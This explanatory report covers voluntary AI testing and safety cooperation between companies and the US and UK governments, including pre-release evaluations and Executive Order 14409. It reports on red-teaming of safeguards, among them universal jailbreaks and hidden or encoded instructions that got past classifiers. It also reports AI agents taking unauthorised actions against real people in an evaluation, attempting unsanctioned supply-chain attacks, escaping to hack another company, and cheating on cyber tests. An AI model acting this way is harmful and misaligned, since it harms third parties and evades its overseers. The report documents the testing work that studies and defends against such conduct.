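# Voluntary cooperation between AI companies and governments: forms, incentives and how to extend it

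## What voluntary initiatives between AI companies and governments are

A voluntary initiative between an AI company and a government is an arrangement with a public purpose that no law requires the company to join or stay in. In one such arrangement, a company gives an unreleased model to government scientists, who look for ways it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. In another, software engineers and nuclear specialists write a filter together. Companies also sign public promises at the White House and warn public agencies about attacks. Most of the companies involved build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

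Much of AI policy rests on voluntary arrangements. Wang, Huang and colleagues observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the European Union has a binding AI Act, but governments elsewhere mostly make recommendations that companies can choose whether to follow. The United States has taken this approach deliberately. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a new model.

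### Three tests

The term "voluntary" is used loosely. In *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, a survey for the OECD, Börkey and Lévêque (1998) found that "charter", "covenant", "code", "accord" and "co-regulation" were all used for roughly the same thing. Three tests define the term more precisely.

First, the company must be able to leave without legal penalty. Leaving may still harm the company, since the officials it disappoints may also award contracts and newspapers may report the withdrawal. People disagree about how severe these consequences can become before an arrangement stops being voluntary, but no court imposes them. Some duties can also continue after a company leaves. For example, a company that left a testing agreement would presumably still have to keep any government secrets it had learned. The agreement can still be voluntary, because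 the duty of secrecy doesn't prevent the company from leaving.

Both sides must also contribute something. The contributions need not be equal, or consist of money. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government access to major new models before and after release, and the government planned to suggest safety improvements in return, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department's measurement agency.)

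The arrangement must also have a public purpose beyond making a sale. This purpose is judged by how the parties use the arrangement. If a firm lets officials test its model because it hopes to look responsible or win government customers, the arrangement still qualifies as long as the testing serves public safety.

| Arrangement | Can the company leave without legal penalty? | Do company and public body both contribute? | Is the purpose public and more than a sale? |
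|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence to release a model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Contract to sell software to an agency | Not while it runs | Yes | No |
| A company's own safety policy | Usually | No | Yes |
| Safety agreement among companies alone | Usually | No | Yes |
| Government testing by agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The row on safety policies is the most debatable. Börkey and Lévêque would count such policies as voluntary approaches because their typology includes unilateral commitments, which are programmes that firms draw up and police themselves. It also includes public voluntary schemes, in which an agency writes a standard and firms choose whether to adopt it, as with the European eco-label, and negotiated agreements, which *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, a collection from the Italian research foundation FEEM, describes as being between industry and public authorities. The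 narrower definition excludes unilateral commitments for a practical reason. Börkey and Lévêque found that industry's own environmental programmes typically set no numerical targets and made no provision for monitoring, reporting or sanctions. They attributed the public's distrust of these programmes partly to the complete absence of public authorities. A policy that a company writes, interprets and can rewrite alone is a matter of corporate governance rather than cooperation, because no second party is involved.

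AI has examples of both remaining types, and at least one hybrid. US testing agreements look like negotiated agreements; officials and companies renegotiated the older ones in 2026. The early-access framework under Executive Order 14409 is a hybrid. Agencies had to design it with AI developers, but the government alone decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.

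### Borderline cases

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, made OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise available to every federal agency for $1 for a year. GSA (2025) called this a "public-private partnership". Six days later GSA (2025) announced the same price for Anthropic's Claude, this time for Congress and the courts as well. These deals look like cooperation because the companies gave up revenue and added training or technical support, and civil servants gained tools they might otherwise have waited years for.

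What came next points the other way. When GSA announced the successor to the OpenAI deal, its acting procurement commissioner, Laura Stanton, explained that agencies had wanted to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". From October 2026 agencies pay for ChatGPT by usage, at a 50% discount. In late November the government price list, GSA's *Buy SI*, showed Claude at 40% off until January 2029. Google, xAI and Perplexity still charged between 25 and 47 cents per agency, under offers that run out in February or March 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).)

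The one-dollar price was a trial price. Agencies still bought the software, ordering it through the Multiple Award Schedule, the standing catalogue for federal purchases. The deals do not meet the purpose criterion for a voluntary initiative. If a company and an agency had used the same access to study where civil servants rely too much on chatbots, and had published the findings, that study would have met the criterion. It makes sense to judge each arrangement separately, because a company can be a vendor to one office and a research partner to another.

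Public pledges are harder to classify because it is not obvious what the government contributes. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from AI companies, on matters such as safety testing and the protection of model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). It provided the occasion and the publicity, but Wang and colleagues found that it created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did afterwards. The government contributed only slightly more to the accord that six companies signed in September 2026. President Trump also signed it and talked of naming about ten people to watch over it, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no legal penalty. Pledges still narrowly pass the tests, because a president can assemble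 rival chief executives and get them to make the same public promise on the same day, which no company could arrange for itself.

### What each side has that the other lacks

AI companies have the models, including unreleased ones, as well as the engineers who built them and records of how people use and misuse them. Anyone can question a released chatbot, but only the developer can provide a version without its safeguards. Developers often do so for government testers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers would learn little about a model's abilities from refusals alone. A model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, and a determined user may later find a way to get the answer.

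Governments have secret knowledge, including how some weapons work, that most company staff are not cleared to see. Someone needs that knowledge to judge whether an answer about weapon design is harmless or alarming. Governments also have a public mandate and legal powers, such as prosecuting hackers and issuing binding security directives to federal agencies. A company can decide what to risk with its own money, but it has a weaker claim to decide what risks everyone else should run. Outsiders also have reason to discount a company's assurance that its own product is safe.

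A government could force companies to provide some of what it lacks, and a company could fill some of its own gaps by hiring former officials. But a law can more easily force a company to deliver a model than make its engineers volunteer their concerns about it, and former officials are not allowed to take secrets with them.

### The main public bodies, and one private one

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within NIST, deals with the companies most often. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing, according to SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy. By November 2026 it had a third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although NIST's page of that title still lists work under the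 old one. Its staff negotiate agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, mostly of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies take part "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, also tests frontier models by agreement with companies. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, US officials planned to work with it to give feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic.

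Two American security agencies hold much of the relevant secret knowledge. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after the country's nuclear weapons and its knowledge of them. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides whether a model is a covered frontier model.

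The Frontier Model Forum is a private association through which the largest developers share safety practices. Wang and colleagues list six members: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. An agreement only among Forum members fails the second test because no public body contributes to it. The Forum still matters because a company that develops a safeguard with an agency can share it with the other members there.

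### Three barriers

The first barrier is between government agencies, because knowledge of AI risks and responsibility for them are spread across government. For the early-access framework alone, Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) in charge, and required them to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. A company may have to answer the same questions several times. Worse, the one office that would recognise a danger may never see the model. Two remedies are CAISI's role as a single point of contact and its TRAINS Taskforce, in which experts from several agencies give feedback on evaluations.

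Rival companies would each gain if the others reported new methods of attack, but each may fear that its own report will expose a weakness or help a competitor. Competition law also gives them reason to be cautious about making joint decisions. Wang and colleagues warn that measures that need coordinated action are less likely to succeed when they are voluntary. A public body can help by acting as a go-between.

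Cooperation between companies and governments is difficult partly because both have secrets to protect. Officials may not show classified material to people without clearance, and companies worry that models worth billions will leak. Executive Order 14409 therefore makes early access subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Cooperation also requires trust, because a company that hands over an unreleased model wants to know who will see the results and what they will do with them.

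Recent events in Washington have made that harder to answer. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at CAISSI, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been reporting informally to a White House office at that office's request. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a version of the same report, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Closer ties to the White House might reduce the barrier between agencies, since a president's staff can settle disputes between departments. They could also make companies warier and give the public less reason to treat a test result as a technical finding.

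### Four forms of cooperation

Testing is the most developed form of voluntary cooperation. It centers on pre-deployment evaluation, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release. This often involves red-teaming, where experts try to make the model fail or do harm so that its developer can fix the fault. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased.

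In a joint safeguard, the agency helps the company fix the faults that testing finds, instead of leaving the repair to the company. Anthropic and NNSA built a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to separate harmful conversations about nuclear matters from harmless ones. This work is more demanding for both sides than testing, because the agency has to turn secret knowledge into something the company can run on its own computers without revealing the secret.

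Pledges are the least demanding form of voluntary initiative. A company publicly promises to do certain things, usually internally, and the government endorses the promise. Pledges can also provide a basis for closer cooperation. NIST presented the 2024 testing agreements as building on the 2023 pledges.

Information-sharing covers warnings about software flaws, misuse and dangerous abilities that companies exchange with agencies, or with rivals through an agency's help. Executive Order 14409 provides for a clearinghouse in which AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and federal agencies coordinate to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches.

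Arrangements often combine these forms. The framework under the same order combines testing with a kind of information-sharing, because the company and the government jointly choose organisations, called "trusted partners", that get a model before the public does, usually so they can strengthen their defences.

### July 2023 to December 2026

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first White House pledges in July 2023. Eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Companies made further safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US testing agreements. The Trump administration renamed the testing body in June 2025 but kept it, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026. Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. The White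 House finalised the resulting framework in August, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), but had not released its text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the six companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

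## Government testing of models before release

By February 2024 the UK AI Security Institute was testing unreleased models, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. It had no power to demand access and relied on a pledge that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers had made the year before. The companies were slow to act on the pledge. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given early access by June 2024. Haven reported in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024) that OpenAI had shared models after their launch, but that it was uncertain whether it had shared any earlier. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

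Much of the difficulty is practical. A company has to give testers secure access to its most valuable product, fit the testing into its launch schedule and decide how much of its engineers' time the testers can have. Haven pointed out that submitting a model hardly disturbs a company's work but produces a shallower evaluation. Continuous discussion makes the evaluation more thorough but takes more work from both sides. The most useful tests so far have involved this kind of discussion.

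### The agreements

CAISI made its first written arrangements in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intentions that is normally not enforceable. NIST announced that the memoranda covered access to major new models and joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The full text was not public.

The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as "ongoing" under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new terms reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the terms changed. The 2024 announcement focused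 on safe and trustworthy AI, and in 2026 NIST also wanted the agreements to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The programme had already completed more than 40 evaluations when the three new companies joined.

CAISI draws on the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) for specialist knowledge that a measurement agency's own staff can't be expected to have. Evaluators from across government can take part in the tests as well as comment on them.

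The British arrangements are similar. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day as CAISI. The Microsoft work covers dangerous abilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. The institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it works with developers to inform governments about AI's risks and to help companies secure their systems. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share findings and access.

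### One evaluation from start to finish

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1. Models have become far more capable since then, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* is detailed enough to show how an evaluation proceeds.

OpenAI gave both institutes access to a version of the model for a limited period before its release on 5 December. This version had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests. In any evaluation, a low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The UK institute has since found that giving AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) more computing power changes their measured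 ability. It has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic gave the two institutes models with every level of protection, from none to the full set of safeguards. The unprotected version let testers see what a harmful answer looked like and score it precisely. They could then check how much of that harm the safeguards stopped.

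Where a model is tested depends on the subject of the test. The 2026 US agreements allow tests in classified environments, which suit subjects such as nuclear weapons, on which NNSA has tested Claude. Testers also need to contain the model, because a capable model without safeguards can do damage during a test. On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, and some agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute has since changed its security arrangements. When it tested how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would behave during a cyber evaluation, it used other AI models to simulate the whole scenario, so no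 action could reach a real target.

The o1 testers used three methods. They asked the model questions, usually with another model grading the answers and a knowledgeable person checking the grades. They ran o1 as an agent, with software tools and a maximum number of steps. Scientific experts also watched the model work, to understand its abilities in more detail than a score allows. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped CAISI with the cyber tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The institutes also compared o1 with four earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether it was an advance.

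| Test of o1 | Institute | o1's score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = the most that humans had achieved) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

o1 led on the American cybersecurity challenges, solving 18 while its nearest rival solved 14, but fell behind on the British tasks. NIST concluded that o1 was mostly level with the other models, though better at cryptography, and warned that small differences might be within the margin of error. An official who saw only one set of results could easily have misjudged o1, which is a good argument for joint testing. In biology, CAISI found o1 about as good as the best earlier models on multiple-choice questions about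 research tasks, and better once it could use specialist software. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before it released o1. They published a summary on 18 December, thirteen days after the release, and called the findings preliminary because they had worked with limited time and resources. The summary contains no recommendation on whether to release the model and mentions no changes that OpenAI made in response.

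The company decides what to do with the findings, and companies can make very different decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulation of a break-in at a small company with weak defences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed about as well in the institute's tests, The Decoder reported. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available in ChatGPT, whereas Anthropic let only a small group use Mythos. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for public release because of its skill at finding serious software flaws.

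### Faults that testing found

The best evidence that testing changes products comes from work on safeguards. Testers who attack a model's safeguards find faults that engineers can fix, while tests of its abilities show officials and the company how dangerous it could be.

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites and other software for its user, and found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting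 them. The attack required knowledge of both computer security and AI agents, and CAISI's team included specialists in each.

Strictly speaking, this was not a success for pre-deployment evaluation. Early access helped CAISI understand how the system worked, but it red-teamed the product after release, so users were exposed to the flaws until OpenAI fixed them.

The UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse earlier in their development. From May 2025 it attacked prototypes while OpenAI strengthened them, and it continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI supplied its internal policy on biological misuse, the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and models without certain guardrails. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others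 separately.

The institute's testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a system's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In some cases harmful material could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed the product's configuration. Other reports led it to train its classifiers further or to correct how it enforced its policies. The institute judged that the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

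Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect attempts to get harmful material out of Claude, before and after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found that hidden instructions could mislead early versions and that the classifiers could miss disguised or encoded harmful requests. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a more general problem, and it redesigned the architecture of its safeguards in response.

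These accounts come from the companies, and both had an interest in appearing responsible. Neither account includes a before-and-after measurement of how often attacks succeeded. Still, the faults were specific and rather embarrassing, and NIST has credited CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements" at both companies. It seems safe to conclude that the testing led to real repairs, though how much it reduced misuse is unknown.

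The testers in these cases had far more access than a chat window provides. Anthropic gave them documents on the design of its safeguards, records of known weaknesses and direct access to the classifiers' scores, and at critical times the teams were in touch every day. Anthropic concluded that sustained work uncovers more complex faults than a single evaluation, and OpenAI concluded much the same. Long collaborations also need some continuity on the government's side, and CAISI has had little. Its director Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, reportedly had to leave after four days, shortly before the May 2026 agreements. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.

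Government testers can find a flaw in a model without being able to confirm that the company has fixed it, as happened when the UK institute tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. In six hours of work, testers developed a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them to try. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from checking how effective the final safeguards were, as The Decoder reported.

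### The GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra results

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must attack without human help. The range, Zero Energy, models the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

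Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weakness, so the models had to find a path into the network that its designers did not know about. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes the aim as testing whether a model can discover and exploit such a path in a business network that experts have reviewed for security.

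| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

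The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a member of the public could use ChatGPT to break into a defended company. Zero Energy was also smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through. The next version will test breaking in separately from moving around inside the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

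The result still isn't reassuring. The institute called it "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than completing the range. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, also suggests rapid progress, although the institute noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. The institute plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy but hasn't yet done so, so the results don't show how OpenAI compares with its rivals.

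The test matters for cooperation because it checked a company's judgement of its own product. "Critical" is the top tier in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous abilities. A model reaches this tier for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. OpenAI rated both Astra models Critical, and the UK institute said its results supported that rating, particularly on the second criterion.

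The support is useful but limited. A simulated network without defenders is an imperfect substitute for a well-defended real one. The institute also agreed with a company that had already chosen its highest risk rating, whereas a tester's independence matters most when the company has underestimated a danger.

It is also unclear whether the test changed the release. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, ending on 13 November, before the launch. OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on the 17th. It launched the model with tighter safeguards against risky cyber requests and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. But OpenAI had been worried about the Astra line for months. In August it said it could not rule out that the first Astra model, then unreleased, had a Critical level of ability. It would probably have strengthened its safeguards without the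 British test.

### What the testers cannot do

Critics object that testers have no power to delay a release, even after an alarming result. Haven noted that the announcement of the first US agreements named no penalty for ignoring the results and did not define what kind of finding would require action. Executive Order 14409 has since created a 30-day window for models above a classified threshold of hacking ability, but the window is also voluntary.

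The public also sees few of the American results. CAISI and the UK institute published joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, and CAISI has since published findings on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K3, whose developers are not among the five companies with announced agreements. It has published no report on most of its 40-odd evaluations. In 2024 Haven had expected CAISI to share its tools and results, as NIST traditionally does, but ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. CAISI did ask for comments that month on draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Such guidance is useful to other testers but doesn't show the public how any particular model performed.

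Without published standards, it is hard to tell whether an evaluation that found no danger means that the model was safe or that the testers looked for the wrong thing. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that CAISI must "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Companies also decide what to submit. The 2024 agreements covered "major" models, and without the text outsiders cannot tell who decides which models qualify. The version tested may differ from the one released, as in effect happened with GPT-5.5. A developer can also decline to take part. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues more broadly that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they have chosen. "Entirely" is too strong, since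 the UK institute designed and ran Zero Energy itself, although it could test GPT-6.2 Astra before release only because OpenAI let it.

Defenders of the arrangements reply, plausibly, that confidentiality and flexibility are what persuade companies to grant such deep access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave testers information about how their safeguards worked, which would be valuable to attackers and competitors. The UK institute said it had needed this access to do the work. If every finding became public automatically, company lawyers would have good reason to offer a finished model and little else. NIST said the 2026 agreements had to be flexible to keep up with rapid advances in AI, and a legal test designed for o1's abilities would have been of little use for GPT-6.2 Astra two years later.

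The British experience suggests that this reply justifies less secrecy than CAISI now practises. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reported that in simulations before its release, the model had attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra before release that November. One company's behaviour over two months doesn't prove that testers never lose access by publishing, and the institute does keep some findings private, such as its biology findings on o1. But testers can reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker while publishing which model they examined, under what conditions and with what overall result.

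A company could promise a minimum testing period, or a written response to serious findings before launch, without revealing anything to competitors, so confidentiality is not an answer to the complaint about delay. NIST mentioned no such promise in either of its announcements of the US agreements.

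## The US framework for early access to models with advanced hacking ability

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a developer whose model is exceptionally good at hacking can give the government up to 30 days to review it before the first outside customers get it. The order is public, but the seven-page framework that officials wrote to carry it out is not. In October the administration refused to give the framework to a non-profit that had sued for it.

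### Mythos and the withdrawn draft

Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes his change of course to a new class of models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that find security flaws extraordinarily fast. Some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the scrutiny that followed. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the investor David Sacks complaining that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

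Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Reports disagree about whether that version was compulsory. The Next Web reported that it contained a mandatory 90-day review and gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. PBS described it as a voluntary collaboration, but said some in the industry had expected a review longer than 30 days. The review period therefore probably got shorter, but it is much less certain that the scheme changed from compulsory to voluntary.

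### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the published order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark tests only for "advanced cyber capabilities". Under the order's wording, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as part of a wider shift in federal policy, from making AI systems themselves safe to protecting those systems and the country's networks from attack.

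The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights this choice because the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST. The order mentions NIST's director only as someone to consult and does not name CAISI, although CAISI does most of the government's testing by agreement.

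Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order leaves the rules on what officials may do with the model during that time to the framework. Officials might be allowed only to test it, or also to use it to search government networks for flaws.

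The order says the trusted partners are meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it sets no qualifications for becoming one. In October, the government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. The joint choice apparently works by companies proposing customers and the office clearing them.

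Section 3(c), which rules out compulsory licences, applies only to section 3. It doesn't affect agencies' powers under other laws, such as export control laws.

### A release calendar

Suppose a company wants to release a model called Heron to the public on 1 June 2027. It plans to use the whole 30-day window and then give trusted partners a month to strengthen their defences.

| Date | Step | What the order sets |
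|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Company asks whether Heron meets the threshold | Company may ask during development |
| 15 March | NSA director designates Heron a covered frontier model | No deadline for an answer |
| 1 April | Government gets access | At most 30 days before partners |
| 1 May | Trusted partners get access | Company and government choose the partners |
| 1 June | Public release | No minimum time after partners |

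The window delays Heron only if the company would otherwise have given its partners access sooner. The company loses 16 days if Heron was ready for them on 15 April, but none if its own safety tests were going to last until the end of April. The company could also offer the government ten days instead of thirty.

During April, the order does not stop the company from training its next model, selling weaker ones or using Heron internally, and the UK AI Security Institute could test Heron at the same time. The company also decides when to release Heron to the public, which could be on 1 May or after half a year of access for partners only. If officials found something alarming on 30 April, they would have no power under the order to delay Heron's release.

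The order's wording puts the government's access and the partners' access one after the other, so a company that wants a full review and a month with partners needs a nearly finished model two months before launch. Press reports, such as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), often describe the government's 30 days as running up to the public release. In that case, the government's access could begin on 2 May, alongside the partners'.

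The framework may also restrict internal use more than the order does. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it limits employees' access to a model during the review, keeps the model in a high-security environment and requires detailed logs of who uses it. Heron's engineers could then lose some or all of their access in April. That might hurt a company that uses its newest model to write software more than a late launch would. But the limits would also address a real danger. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) points out that companies' private use of unreleased models has been a gap in earlier proposals, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had a part in the escape of AI agents that hacked another company in July.

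### The framework nobody published

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark that Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes from press reports. The order doesn't require publication.

Officials went over the framework with invited companies at the White House the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were there, and Nolan reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft and several smaller companies to the list. Some guests may have learned little, since one of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework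 itself. Uninvited companies learned about it from the press.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". The definition leaves out open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to release instead of early ones.

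The framework excludes open models, which leaves a large gap. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI release powerful open models, so the framework would not cover those models even if the developers wanted to take part, which they probably don't. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Smaller American developers of open models worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. At the August meeting, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

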